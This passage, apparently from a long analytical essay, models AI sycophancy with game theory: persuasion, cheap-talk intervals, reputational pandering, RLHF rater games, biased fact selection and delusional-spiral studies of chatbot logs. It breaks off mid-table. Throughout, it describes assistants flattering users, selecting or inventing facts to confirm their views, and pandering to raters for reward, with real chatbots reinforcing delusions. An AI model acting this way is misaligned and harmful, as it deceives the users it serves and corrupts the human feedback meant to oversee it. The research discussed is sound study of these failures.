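The two papers differ partly in how they let a receiver treat unexpected evidence. Arieli and Stewart's main theorem allows her to draw any conclusion from it, even to disbelieve proof that the plan is sound. If she must accept such proof and the sender cares only about her action, their condition is the same as that of Dai and colleagues. It seems more reasonable to assume that users accept proof, and the case for persuasion payoffs is then strongest when the assistant offers checkable evidence for a yes-or-no decision. Neither paper's results cover a bare opinion such as "your plan looks solid", which the user cannot check.

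Payments can replace checkable evidence if the outcome later becomes known. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (Geffner, 2026) lets a sender commit to payments that depend on the outcome, and shows that secretly drawing one of several contracts at random can reproduce the persuasion payoff. In the café case, suppose that with probability 0.625 the assistant must pay a penalty larger than the value of approval whenever a user approves an unsound plan, and otherwise owes nothing. Users know these odds, but only the assistant knows which contract applies. It discourages all unsound plans if the penalty applies and encourages them all otherwise. An unsound plan is therefore encouraged 37.5 percent of the time, exactly as in the persuasion solution, and the assistant never has to pay.

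### Crawford and Sobel's intervals

Cheap talk can carry some information if the two sides partly agree about what the receiver should believe. In Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the sender divides the possible states into intervals and reports only which interval contains the true state.

Suppose the state is the quality of a user's manuscript, from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The user wants her estimate to equal the true quality, and the assistant wants it to be 0.12 higher. Each loses the square of the distance between her estimate and the one they want.

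She can't trust an exact number, because the assistant would add 0.12 to it. She can't subtract 0.12 either, because an assistant that expected this would add 0.24. But the assistant can credibly tell her whether the quality is above or below 0.26. After "below" her best estimate is 0.13, the middle of that interval, and after "above" it is 0.63. If the quality is exactly 0.26, the assistant wants her to believe 0.38, which is 0.25 away from both estimates, so it is indifferent between the messages. If the quality is lower, it prefers that she believe 0.13, and if higher, 0.63, so it has no reason to misreport.

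The same indifference holds at every cut, so each interval is longer than the one below it by four times the bias, here 0.48. Two intervals of lengths x and x + 0.48 must add up to 1, so x is 0.26. Three intervals don't fit, because their total length would be more than 1.44. Smaller biases allow more intervals, up to three at 0.08, four at 0.04 and seven at 0.01. A bias of 0.25 or more leaves only one interval, and the user learns nothing. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found incorrect statements in the original proof that such equilibria exist and gave a correct proof of the theorem.

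These numbers are upper limits. Cheap talk always has another equilibrium in which the user ignores the assistant and the assistant's messages carry no information. (Hasani Balyani and colleagues use the limits as a benchmark for language models, which revealed far more than the theory allows.)

Knowing whether the quality is above or below 0.26 removes about 58 percent of the user's average squared error. The assistant would also prefer her to know more, because its average loss is about 0.050 and would fall to 0.12 squared, or 0.014, if it could commit to telling the truth. Commitment would therefore make the assistant honest in this game, whereas with the café owner, who either approves or doesn't, it let the assistant gain by mixing truth with false encouragement.

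### A bias toward the user's own view

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the sender always pushes in the same direction. A sycophantic assistant's direction would depend on the user: it would want a higher estimate from someone who thinks well of her manuscript and a lower one from someone who thinks badly of it. We can model this by assuming the assistant wants the user's estimate to be a weighted average of the manuscript's true quality and her stated view. Its bias is then zero when she is right and grows with her error.

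Suppose she says the quality is 0.5 and the assistant puts a weight of 0.6 on her view. The assistant then wants her to believe 0.66 if the true quality is 0.9, and 0.34 if it is 0.1. The same indifference condition now leaves two intervals, divided at her stated view of 0.5. She can learn whether the manuscript is better or worse than she thought, but not by how much. The assistant can credibly tell her this even with a strong pull toward her view, because they both want the same estimate when she is right.

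If the weight on her view is 0.4, there is another equilibrium, with cuts at about 0.14 and 0.86. The assistant corrects her when she is badly wrong, but in the other 71 percent of cases its message leaves her at 0.5, which amounts to endorsing what she said.

An experimenter looking for a constant upward or downward bias could miss this kind of sycophancy, because errors in opposite directions would cancel out across users with different views.

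### Pandering to look well informed

An assistant may also gain from seeming knowledgeable, whatever the user ends up believing about her plan. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed how this leads employees to agree with their supervisors. In the model, as outlined in Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men*, a boss has a rough estimate of a number and wants an employee to work hard at measuring it more accurately. If nobody will ever learn anything more about the number, she can reward him only for coming close to her estimate, so he has a reason to report what he thinks she believes. Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay so that its workers stay honest.

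A person who rates an assistant's replies without knowing the right answer is in much the same position as the boss. Learning the answer later helps but does not remove the problem. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) studies an expert who wants to look accurate to an evaluator who will compare his report with what happens.

In the simplest version, there are two states and the expert receives a signal pointing to one of them. Suppose his signal is right 70 percent of the time, on average over how able he might be, and both he and the user start out 80 percent sure that her plan is sound. If his signal points to "unsound", the probability that the plan is sound is still

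(0.8 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

He looks best if he turns out to be right, so he says "sound" anyway. He would say this whatever his signal, so she learns nothing from him. He has a reason to be truthful only if the prior is between 30 and 70 percent.

This expert agrees with the user because agreeing is the safer prediction, not because he wants to please anyone or has a stake in what she decides. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that when the expert's signals are more detailed, complete honesty is almost never an equilibrium. In their main examples, the expert shifts his report toward what the evaluator already expects, because she would suspect that an extreme prediction came from a poor signal. They also found, in *Professional Advice* (2002), that such an expert can convey the direction of his information but not its strength, much like the assistant that can say only "better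 than you thought" or "worse".

*Looking into Crystal Balls*, by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, tests the theory in a laboratory. As predicted, people reported more truthfully when the state was more uncertain and when evaluators assumed that reporters always told the truth. Some other behaviour did not fit the standard theory.

In Gentzkow and Shapiro's 2006 model of newspapers, rational readers reward a newspaper with more trust when it tells them what they already believe. Suppose a reader is 80 percent sure how a story will turn out, and thinks a newspaper is equally likely to be always right or merely guessing. If it reports what she expected, her confidence that it is well informed rises from 50 to 62 percent. If it reports the opposite, her confidence drops to 29 percent. According to Chicago Booth's *Spin Cycle*, the newspaper's incentive to be truthful in this model grows with the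 chance that the truth comes out after publication.

If the same holds for assistants, they should pander least on questions users can easily check, such as whether a program runs, and most on questions whose answers nobody ever finds out. Anthropic's figures fit this pattern, showing more sycophancy in conversations about relationships and spirituality than in personal guidance as a whole. But people may also want comfort more in those conversations, so the figures do not show that reputation is the cause.

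An adviser who wants the listener to accept some proposal has a related incentive. In Che, Dessein and Kartik's *Pandering to Persuade* (2013), an agent recommends one of several projects, and the listener can reject them all. The agent shares the listener's preferences among the projects but gives no weight to what she could gain by rejecting them. When rejecting is moderately attractive, he leans toward recommending projects that look better to her, even if another project would be better for both of them.

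### An expert, a quack and a judge

Hörner and Onuchic (2026) show in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* that competition between speakers can restore honesty. They apply their model to RLHF, in which people compare two replies and choose the better one.

The state is a number between −1 and 1, with every value equally likely. There are two speakers, an expert who knows the state exactly and a "quack" who knows nothing about it. They give the judge their answers at the same time, and each wants her to choose him. She wants to choose the expert but doesn't know which speaker he is. Her own estimate of the state is off by a random amount up to some limit. In the AI application, the expert is an assistant with access to the source or tool that a question requires, the quack is an assistant without it, and the judge is a human rater with some background knowledge.

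Suppose the judge's estimate is never off by more than 0.25. She can then rule out any answer further than that from her estimate. The expert's true answer always passes this test, so if the quack's answer fails, she knows who the expert is and what the state is. If both answers pass, she has to choose between two plausible speakers.

If the judge tossed a coin, the quack would pander by avoiding answers near the edges of the range. Her estimate is more likely to fall near an answer in the middle, so middling answers are more likely to pass. An answer of 0, in the middle, passes 25 percent of the time, while an answer of 1, at the edge, passes 12.5 percent of the time. The judge could use the quack's avoidance of the edges to identify him.

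In the judge's best equilibrium, the expert tells the truth and the quack draws his answer at random from the whole range, so that his answers have the same overall distribution as the true ones. When both answers are plausible, the judge is equally likely to be right whichever speaker she picks. She can therefore favour the more extreme answer at no cost to herself. Hörner and Onuchic work out how strongly she must favour it to keep the quack from preferring any answer over another:

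| Quack's answer | Chance it is plausible | Chance of winning with a coin toss | How often the judge picks it if plausible | Chance of winning in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 12.5% | 46% | 11.5% |
| 0.75 or −0.75 | 22% | 10.9% | 52% | 11.5% |
| 1 or −1 | 12.5% | 6.3% | 92% | 11.5% |

An "extreme" answer here is one that seems less plausible to the judge before she hears it, not one that is politically extreme. Hörner and Onuchic interpret the middling answers as sycophantic because the rater is already inclined to accept them.

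The tie-break also keeps the expert honest. Once no answer has a general advantage, his only advantage is knowing which answer is sure to pass the judge's test, and a false answer might fail it. In this example, the judge chooses the expert 88.5 percent of the time and learns the state with certainty 77 percent of the time. If the judge's idea could be off by up to 0.5, the expert would still answer truthfully, but she would choose him only 79 percent of the time.

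The judge could not do better by announcing a selection rule in advance or by arranging a more elaborate debate. If the expert is truthful, the judge wins exactly when the quack loses, so their game is zero-sum, and commitment has no value in a zero-sum game. She also never has to reward an answer she finds less credible.

Ottaviani and Sørensen's expert panders because his reward depends directly on how able the evaluator thinks he is. Two speakers who seem equally credible must then get equal rewards, which has the same effect as the coin toss. Hörner and Onuchic's judge makes a choice, so she can treat two speakers differently even if they seem equally credible.

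### When the quack still panders

The quack may pander again if some answers are more likely to be true than others. If true answers cluster around the middle of the range, an extreme answer is rarely correct. When the clustering is mild, the quack may still copy the whole distribution of true answers. When it is strong enough, he stops giving answers beyond some cut-off and copies the distribution only within it.

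A good reputation has a similar effect. Suppose the judge thinks that speaker 1 is the expert with probability 0.6 and speaker 2 with probability 0.4. If speaker 1 is the quack, he keeps to answers between −0.67 and 0.67 (0.4 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 0.67). If speaker 2 is the quack, he still uses the whole range. If the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, the judge picks speaker 1 whenever his answer is plausible, and if he is the quack, he need only stay within the middle half of the range.

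In the basic model, the judge's error cannot exceed a fixed limit, so an answer is either possible or impossible. If large errors are possible but rare, the quack uses every answer but gives moderate ones more often than they are true. The expert remains truthful in all these cases.

Hörner and Onuchic predict from this that an AI's false answers come from assistants that lack the information they need, and that these answers are more sycophantic where correct answers are tightly clustered or where the assistant already has a good reputation. An experimenter could test the prediction about reputation by giving users the same assistant under a trusted name and an unknown one, and checking whether its errors under the trusted name are closer to what users already believed.

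### What the result depends on

The judge in this model wants only to find the better-informed speaker, but human raters have other preferences. Sharma and colleagues found that replies were more likely to win comparisons when they matched the user's beliefs, whereas Hörner and Onuchic's judge has to favor the less expected answer when she cannot tell two replies apart. If raters don't do the same, speakers again have an incentive to pander. Even if they do, the truthful equilibrium is only the best of many, and in the worst the judge learns nothing from either speaker.

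The model also requires that one speaker, the expert, know everything relevant that the other, the quack, knows. The quack may have some information, but only a noisier version of the expert's. The proof of honesty no longer applies if the two have independent sources, as two assistants built by different companies might well have. Developers also often compare two replies from the same model, and then there may be no better-informed speaker to identify.

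The judge must choose one of two speakers who answer simultaneously. If the second speaks after hearing the first, and the judge's error is below 0.25, she does worse in every equilibrium with a truthful expert. Most users, however, see only one reply. Hörner and Onuchic analyse a single speaker whom the judge compares with a fixed alternative. They find that the expert can still be truthful, but the quack sometimes gives too many extreme answers. An extreme answer that proves plausible is strong evidence of expertise, so the quack can gain by bluffing.

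The most important assumption for sycophancy is that the judge keeps her estimate to herself. Suppose she includes it in her question, as users do in agreement tests. The quack can then spread his answers around her estimate as true answers would be spread, so they are all plausible and she has no private knowledge left to catch him with. Her chance of choosing the expert falls from 88.5 percent to 50, and the quack's errors follow the view she states.

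## The biased-selection view: true facts chosen to match what the user just said

The quack fits his answer to the judge's stated estimate so that he will be chosen. An assistant could do much the same without that motive, just by looking for material that fits what the user has said. It mentions the busy street if the café owner says her plan is sound, and the rent if she says she is having second thoughts. Both replies are true, and neither is meant to sway her decision. She is misled only if she treats the fact she hears as a fair sample of all the facts.

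*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found a similar pattern in chatbots answering questions about the news. When a question contained a false premise, the models often accepted it, searched for information consistent with it and built an answer from the results. GPT-5 accepted false premises 64 percent of the time, and Gemini 3 Pro, the best at spotting them, did so 20 percent of the time. Because these answers started from a falsehood, they did not consist only of true facts. But a search that begins from the user's account of events tends to find support for it, whether or not any part of the system aims for the user's approval.

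### Examples drawn from the user's own hypothesis

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) work out what happens to a user who reasons correctly from a chatbot's evidence but doesn't know how the chatbot chose it. The user has seen some data and assigns a probability to each of several hypotheses. She tells the chatbot one hypothesis, picked at random according to those probabilities. An impartial chatbot would reply with data from the real process, and after enough replies she would settle on the truth, provided it was among her hypotheses. A sycophantic chatbot replies with the kind of example she would see if her stated hypothesis were true, and she updates as though it came from the real process.

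Her belief then goes nowhere on average. Let p(h) be her probability for hypothesis h, and let P(d) be the chance of receiving example d, averaged over the hypotheses she might have stated. P(d) is also the denominator in her own use of Bayes' rule, so it cancels:

average new belief in h = sum over d of P(d) × [p(d given h) × p(h) ÷ P(d)] = p(h)

The last step holds because the chances of all the possible examples, given h, add up to 1.

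Individual users' beliefs do change, though. Suppose many people start by giving three hypotheses probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent, and the third is true. Each person then hears example after example that fits what she said. In the long run, about half will be sure of the first hypothesis, 30 percent of the second and 20 percent of the third. The group's average belief will be the same as at the start, although almost nobody will still hold it. An impartial source would have convinced nearly all of them that the third hypothesis is true.

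This argument works even if the user is diligent and doesn't prefer good news. Taken together, the examples even appear with the frequencies she expects, so she would notice a problem only if she saw that they change with what she says.

### The rule-discovery experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested the argument on 557 people with a version of psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 puzzle. Players saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers must be even. A player who guesses "numbers that go up by two" is wrong, but a sequence such as 8-10-12 will seem to confirm her guess.

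The game had three rounds. In each one the player saw a sequence, stated her hypothesis and rated her confidence in it from 0 to 100. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 ran the game and supplied the second and third sequences, under one of five sets of instructions:

| Condition | What the AI did | Players who found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Showed even numbers from a fixed list, whatever the player said | 29.5% |
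| Disconfirming | Showed even numbers that broke her hypothesis, such as 2-8-14 | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | Praised her thinking, with no instructions about sequences | 11.8% |
| Confirming | Showed even numbers that fitted her hypothesis, such as 8-10-12 | 8.4% |
| Default | Ran the game with no further instructions | 5.9% |

Between the first and last rounds, confidence rose by 9.5 points in the confirming condition and 5.4 in the default one. It fell by 20.6 points in the disconfirming condition and 56.8 in the random one. Because most players held a wrong hypothesis, much of that fall was progress.

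The difference between random sequences and the default chatbot is large and very unlikely to be due to chance, although Batista and Griffiths had not listed that comparison among their predictions. Dropout was higher in the random condition, where 16.1 percent of people gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8 percent in the confirming condition. This could have inflated the random group's success rate if the people who left were the ones who were stuck. But even if a fifth of the group had left without the answer, its success rate would have been about 24 percent, still four times the default rate.

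Some of the other comparisons are weaker. The 5.7-point gap between the confirming and disconfirming conditions could easily be chance. The default chatbot did significantly worse than the disconfirming one only on a one-sided test (p = 0.043). Batista and Griffiths also report that discovery rates in the default and confirming conditions were statistically equivalent, but their test allowed a difference of up to 11.9 percentage points, which is larger than either discovery rate. The similar rise in confidence is better evidence that the two behaved alike, since confidence fell sharply in the other two conditions for which they give figures.

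Players whom the AI praised found the rule at least as often as those with the default chatbot (11.8 and 5.9 percent). This comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the view that the choice of examples hurt players here more than a flattering tone did. Batista and Griffiths list several possible reasons why an unprompted model would choose confirming examples. One is training on people's ratings. Another is that the model treats a stated hypothesis as a request to check it and supplies a case where it works, which would involve no payoff from approval.

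The task was abstract, with nothing at stake, and took a median of 5.4 minutes. Players also had no strong opinions about the rule beforehand, unlike people discussing politics or their own plans.

### A conversation in rounds

The chatbot in Batista and Griffiths' proof produces examples as if the user were right, and the proof holds whether or not the examples are real. In 2026, researchers at MIT and the University of Washington built a model that separates inventing evidence from selecting it. They wanted to explain "delusional spiralling", in which people come out of long chatbot conversations convinced of outlandish things. According to The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove*, their paper cites nearly 300 documented cases and at least 14 deaths.

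The state in the model is a yes-or-no fact, such as whether vaccines are safe. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states a view. If she is 70 percent sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so with probability 0.7, and says that they are safe with probability 0.3.
2. The bot privately observes two facts, such as the day's headlines. Each fact supports a given view with probability 0.6 if that view is true and 0.4 if it is false.
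3. The bot reports one fact to her.
4. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

The sycophancy rate is the probability that, in any round, the bot gives the reply that most increases the user's confidence in the view she has just stated. Otherwise, it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully. When it is being sycophantic, a hallucinating bot can make up a supporting fact, but a factual bot has to report one of the two real ones, even if both count against her view.

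The naive user assumes the bot is impartial. The informed user knows that it may be sycophantic but doesn't know how often. She at first considers every rate of sycophancy from 0 to 100 percent equally likely, and updates her estimate of the rate along with her view of the state.

The bot's objective covers only the current round. If the user changes her mind, its next sycophantic reply supports the new view. Any lasting delusion comes from a feedback loop in which a supporting fact makes her more confident, so she is more likely to state the same view again and get another supporting fact.

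In this model, a catastrophic spiral means that she becomes at least 99 percent sure of the false view at any point in 100 rounds. She starts at 50 percent. For a naive user, each supporting fact multiplies the odds by 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5, and each opposing fact divides them by 1.5. Twelve more supporting facts than opposing ones will take her past 99 percent.

### One round with a factual bot

Suppose a factual bot has a sycophancy rate of 100 percent, and a user has just stated a view she thinks is 50 percent likely to be true. The bot finds a supporting fact unless both facts go against her view. If her view is false, both facts go against it with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so she hears support 64 percent of the time. If her view is true, she hears support 84 percent of the time.

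| The reported fact | Chance if her view is true | Chance if it is false | Naive user's belief afterwards | Correct belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports her view | 84% | 64% | 60% | 57% |
| Opposes her view | 16% | 36% | 40% | 31% |

The correct belief after a supporting fact is 0.84 ÷ (0.84 + 0.64), or about 0.57. The naive user's error in a single round is small. She overweights supporting facts and underweights opposing ones. This bot gives an opposing fact only when neither of the two facts it looked at supports her.

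The errors add up if she keeps stating the same false view. In 100 rounds she will hear roughly 64 supporting facts and 36 opposing ones. She counts 28 more for than against, which puts her odds at about 85,000 to 1 in favour of the falsehood. A user who knew how the bot chose its facts would conclude from the same 100 messages that the odds are about 130,000 to 1 against it.

That second user learns faster than she would from an impartial bot. She needs roughly 40 rounds to become 99 percent sure that the view is false, compared with about 60 if the bot reported one fact at random each time, because each of the sycophantic bot's replies depends on both facts it looked at. So selecting facts to match the user's view doesn't necessarily destroy information for a user who understands how they were selected.

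This advantage depends on the bot having only two facts to choose from. With ten, it would find support 99.4 percent of the time for a false view and 99.99 percent of the time for a true one. A supporting fact should then move the user only from 50 percent to 50.1, but it still moves the naive user to 60. A chatbot that can search the whole web is closer to the ten-fact case, so the two-fact case understates what selection can do.

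### The four combinations of bot and user

The team simulated 10,000 conversations at each sycophancy rate from 0 to 100 percent, in steps of 10, for each combination.

With a hallucinating bot and a naive user, spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial bot even at a sycophancy rate of 10 percent. At 100 percent, half of the users spiralled. The bot's replies then have nothing to do with the facts, so chance alone determines whether the user becomes certain of the truth or of the falsehood.

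With a factual bot and a naive user, spirals were less common, but they still increased with the sycophancy rate and were significantly more frequent than the baseline at rates of 10 percent or higher.

The rules are simple enough that one can also calculate a naive user's chances directly. This table gives the probability that she ever becomes 99 percent sure of the falsehood, if the conversation can go on for as long as it likes:

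| Sycophancy rate | Factual bot | Hallucinating bot |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 6% | 31% |
| 80% | 12% | 44% |
| 100% | 15% | 50% |

Stopping after 100 rounds makes the figures somewhat lower. Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, re-ran the model with a hallucinating bot for 50 rounds, counting only users who were deluded at the end. The share of deluded users was 44.5 percent at a sycophancy rate of 0.8 and 50.6 percent at a rate of 1.

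Made-up facts would mislead some naive users even without sycophancy. The team tested this with a bot that sometimes answered at random, regardless of what the user had said. If every answer is random, a naive user's belief moves up or down as if by coin toss, and she has about a 23 percent chance of reaching 99 percent confidence in the falsehood within 100 rounds. The sycophantic bot did more harm at every rate above zero because it reinforces any drift in the user's belief.

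Informed users spiralled far less often, at rates the team charted on a scale that ends at about 1.5 percent. With a hallucinating bot, they spiralled significantly more often than with an impartial bot at sycophancy rates from 10 to 50 percent. The risk declined at higher rates because constant agreement makes sycophancy easy to detect. With a factual bot, spirals became more frequent as sycophancy rose, and were significantly above the baseline from 20 percent. The factual bot was more dangerous for these users than the hallucinating one. The team attributes this to selected facts being harder to detect than invented ones.

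The team describes its rational user as an upper limit on how well people might resist. The Decoder fairly cautions that the model reduces complicated beliefs to a binary question and doesn't show how often real users spiral.

### When a false belief sustains itself

A naive user who is nearly certain of a falsehood will state it in almost every round. A factual bot with sycophancy rate s then gives her a supporting fact with probability 0.4 + 0.24s. Her confidence tends to grow if this probability is above one half and to fall if it is below, in which case only a run of bad luck can keep it high. The probability reaches one half at a sycophancy rate of about 42 percent. For a hallucinating bot, the probability is 0.4 + 0.6s, which reaches one half at about 17 percent.

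*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) finds a similar threshold in a model where belief changes continuously. Belief is measured by its log odds, H, which is zero at 50 percent. The user's own reasoning pulls H back toward its starting value, while the bot's feedback pushes H further from zero at a rate of a × H, where a is the product of how strongly the bot echoes the user and how much she likes flattery.

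If she has no leaning of her own and switches from each view to the other at a rate r, the outcome depends on whether a is larger than 2r. Her belief returns to 50 percent when a is below 2r, but above that threshold 50 percent is unstable, and any small tilt grows until she favors one view. With r = 0.5 and a = 2, for example, she ends up about 90 percent sure of one view and stays there until strong outside evidence changes her mind. Ghosh and colleagues treat a factual bot that cherry-picks as a source whose evidence leans toward the user in proportion to her belief, which in the model only increases a.

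They assumed the form of this feedback rather than estimating it from conversations. Their user is vulnerable because of a taste for flattery, whereas the MIT and Washington team's naive user has no such taste and only misunderstands the bot. In both models, a loop of this kind has a tipping point, so a modest increase in sycophancy could matter little in one system and a great deal in another.

### How often an informed user can go wrong

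The team concludes that even an ideal Bayesian user is vulnerable. It is possible to say how vulnerable without running any simulations.

Suppose the informed user starts at even odds on the false view. After each reply, she calculates L, the probability of all the replies so far if the view is true divided by their probability if it is false. She doesn't know the sycophancy rate, so she averages each probability over all the rates she considers possible. L starts at 1 and, because she began at even odds, always equals her current odds in favour of the false view.

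Each new reply multiplies L by (its chance if the view is true) ÷ (its chance if the view is false). The view is in fact false, so replies turn up with their second set of chances, and the average multiplier is

sum over replies of (chance if false) × (chance if true ÷ chance if false) = sum of (chance if true) = 1

With the factual bot that always selects, this is 0.64 × (0.84 ÷ 0.64) + 0.36 × (0.16 ÷ 0.36) = 0.84 + 0.16 = 1. L may go up or down, but its expected next value always equals its present value, which makes it a martingale.

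By Ville's inequality, a martingale that starts at 1 and never becomes negative has at most a 1/c chance of ever reaching a level c. This is because ending each conversation as soon as L reaches c cannot raise the average of L above 1. If more than a fraction 1/c of conversations ended at c, those alone would raise the average above 1.

Being 99 percent sure means having odds of 99 to 1, so an informed user who starts at even odds reaches 99 percent confidence in a falsehood at most 1/99 of the time, or about 1 percent. This limit holds however long she talks to the bot, and whether the bot selects facts or invents them, as long as she knows which replies each kind of bot would give. The limit applies to the average over her prior for the sycophancy rate, so she may do a little worse at some rates if she does better at others.

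The naive user has no such protection. She thinks a supporting fact multiplies the odds by 1.5 and an opposing one by two thirds. If she keeps stating a false view, the factual bot gives her a supporting fact 64 percent of the time, and her odds in favour of the falsehood grow without limit, by an average of 20 percent per round (0.64 × 1.5 + 0.36 × 0.67 = 1.2).

The team's results for informed users agree with this bound. Sycophancy makes their spirals more common, but by no more than about one percentage point, and even an impartial bot misleads 0.8 percent of naive users through bad luck. Konigsberg used shorter conversations and found lower rates still for informed users, below 0.2 percent at every level of sycophancy. Rates as high as half of all users appear only when users are mistaken about how the bot chooses its replies. The naive user's arithmetic can reasonably be called rational,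 but she starts from a false premise, which accounts for nearly all of the harm.

One percent of a very large user base is still many people. The bound is also looser for smaller errors: by the same argument, an informed user could become 90 percent sure of a falsehood up to 11 percent of the time. It is looser too for someone who already thinks the falsehood 80 percent likely. She starts with odds of 4 to 1, so she could reach 99 percent up to 4 percent of the time.

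The requirement that she know the possible bots is hard to meet. If she assigns a prior probability of only 10 percent to the kind of bot she is talking to, the guarantee for that bot weakens from 1 percent to about 10 percent. If she assigns it 2 percent, the guarantee is about 50 percent, which is as bad as the naive user's worst case. Real users would have to know how many facts the assistant had to choose from, whether it makes things up, and whether two of its points come from the same source. They couldn't learn this from a general suspicion of flattery. Eugene Torres, an accountant, came to believe during weeks of chatbot use that he was trapped in a false universe, even though, according to The Decoder, he had recognised the chatbot's flattery.

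### How far this is Bayesian persuasion

Konigsberg describes the team's model as an application of Bayesian persuasion to chatbots. The informed user resembles Kamenica and Gentzkow's receiver, and the limit on how often she can be wrong is the same as in the café example. With a prior of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.99, the approval-maximising assistant could encourage only 1 in 99 unsound plans. Even a sender who designed every reply to produce false certainty could not exceed that rate against a user who understood the design.

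The sender, however, differs from a persuader, who holds back some encouragement so that the rest stays believable. Here the sender is a sycophantic bot that picks whichever fact pleases the user most at that moment, regardless of how this affects its credibility.

One could say that the bot has a payoff, namely the user's confidence in the view she has just stated. But that payoff is linear in her belief, and linear payoffs give a sender nothing to gain from an informed receiver. The one-round example confirms this. A user who has just stated a view at 50 percent hears support 74 percent of the time, averaged over whether she is right. If she interprets the replies correctly, her average confidence afterwards is

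0.74 × 0.568 + 0.26 × 0.308 = 0.50

so the bot has gained nothing by selecting. The naive user's average is 0.74 × 0.60 + 0.26 × 0.40, or about 0.55. The bot's whole gain of five percentage points comes from her mistake about the policy.

The two models also differ in how often confident people are right. In Bayesian persuasion, 99 percent of the receivers who are 99 percent sure are right, but among naive users of a fully sycophantic hallucinating bot, only half of those who are that sure are right. The naive users' beliefs still average out to the prior, as Batista and Griffiths' proof would suggest, so to detect the problem an experimenter would have to check how often people are right at each level of confidence.

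An informed user mostly misses out on information, as in the persuasion model. When the team's informed user talks to a very sycophantic hallucinating bot, she works out that it is unreliable, and her confidence stays near 50 percent. She learns little but does not become sure of anything false.

### What users pass on to others

Konigsberg adds a listener who talks with the user for ten rounds after she has talked to the bot. The user honestly reports observations, drawn according to what she now believes, and the listener takes them at face value. The listener's belief in the truth ends up 11.4 percentage points lower if a naive user has talked to a fully sycophantic hallucinating bot than if she has talked to an impartial one. For an informed user the difference is 9.8 points, even though she is hardly ever deluded herself. Konigsberg concludes that vigilance protects the user but not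 the people she talks to, and compares the informed user to an asymptomatic carrier of a disease.

A simpler explanation for the figures is that Konigsberg's measure depends on the average belief, which is nearly the same for both groups. At full sycophancy, about half of the naive users are sure of the truth and half are sure of the falsehood, so their average is about 50 percent. The informed users have mostly stayed at 50 percent. The effect on listeners differs, however, because some naive users actively spread the falsehood, while informed users have little to pass on. Most of the "contagion" from informed users is the absence of knowledge that they would have had, and shared, if the bot had been impartial.

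That is a real loss to the listener, but not a hidden distortion. A listener who asked the informed user "how sure are you?" would learn of it from the answer.

When the bot can only select among true facts, the effect on the listener falls to 1.6 points if the user is naive. If the user is informed, the effect is too small for the simulation to detect.

### Evidence from delusional conversations

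These models all depend on a loop in which the user and the chatbot influence each other. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked for such a loop in the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. The logs contain 390,447 messages. Most participants came from a support group for people who felt chatbots had harmed them. Many of the delusions were about the chatbot being conscious or about grand pseudoscientific theories.

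A language model labelled 15.3 percent of the users' messages and 28.6 percent of the chatbots' messages as endorsing a delusion. The labels are rough. When the model flagged a user's message, the majority of three human raters agreed with it two thirds of the time, and the raters often disagreed among themselves.

Mehta and colleagues then fitted a statistical model in which every delusional message makes later ones more likely, with an effect that fades over time. In the model, the user and the chatbot each influence their own later messages and the other's. To test for a loop, the researchers removed the chatbot's influence on the user and fitted the model again. The fit was much worse (a likelihood-ratio statistic of 2,988 on 3 degrees of freedom), so what the chatbot had said helped to predict what the user would say next, even given everything she had said before.

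The four paths differed in strength and in how long they lasted:

| Path | Immediate strength | Half-life, in turns | Average influence over the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User to herself | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

The strengths and averages are in log-odds, so an average of 0.38 means the odds of a delusional message were multiplied by about 1.5, and 1.09 means they were multiplied by about 3. A delusional message from the user strongly affected the chatbot's next reply, but the effect faded within a couple of turns. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer.

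This supports the part of the biased-selection view in which the user and the chatbot reinforce each other, but it does not prove that the chatbots changed what anyone believed. Mehta and colleagues could not ethically run an experiment that encouraged people's delusions, so they inferred influence from the timing of messages. A turn to a mystical subject could by itself make delusional messages more likely from both sides for a while, and this could appear as influence in the model's estimates. The participants had also suffered unusually serious episodes, so the estimates may not apply to ordinary users.

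The largest average in the table is for the path from a chatbot's earlier messages to its later ones, which the simulated bots do not have. The simulated bots' sycophantic replies depend only on the view the user has just stated, so if she changes her mind, their replies change too. The real chatbots tended to continue in the direction of their own earlier messages, so a user who began to doubt a belief could find the chatbot still supporting it.

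The messages were also cruder than selective disclosure. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), which describes the same conversations, found that 37.5 percent of the chatbots' messages ascribed grand significance to the user, and that chatbots sometimes dismissed counter-evidence. One chatbot told a user that his idea was the kind that becomes intellectual property worth billions. In theory, carefully chosen true facts are enough to mislead a naive user, but these users also received praise and false claims, so their logs cannot show how much selection alone would have misled them.

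## What agreement rates cannot show and a controlled experiment can

Two assistants advise users who all believe their plans are sound, but only half of the plans are. The first assistant agrees with 75 percent of users, picked at random. The second agrees with every user whose plan is sound and with half of those whose plan is not, so it also agrees with 75 percent of users overall.

| | Agrees if sound | Agrees if unsound | Agreement rate | Chance the plan is sound after "I agree" | After "I disagree" |
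|---|---|---|---|---|---|
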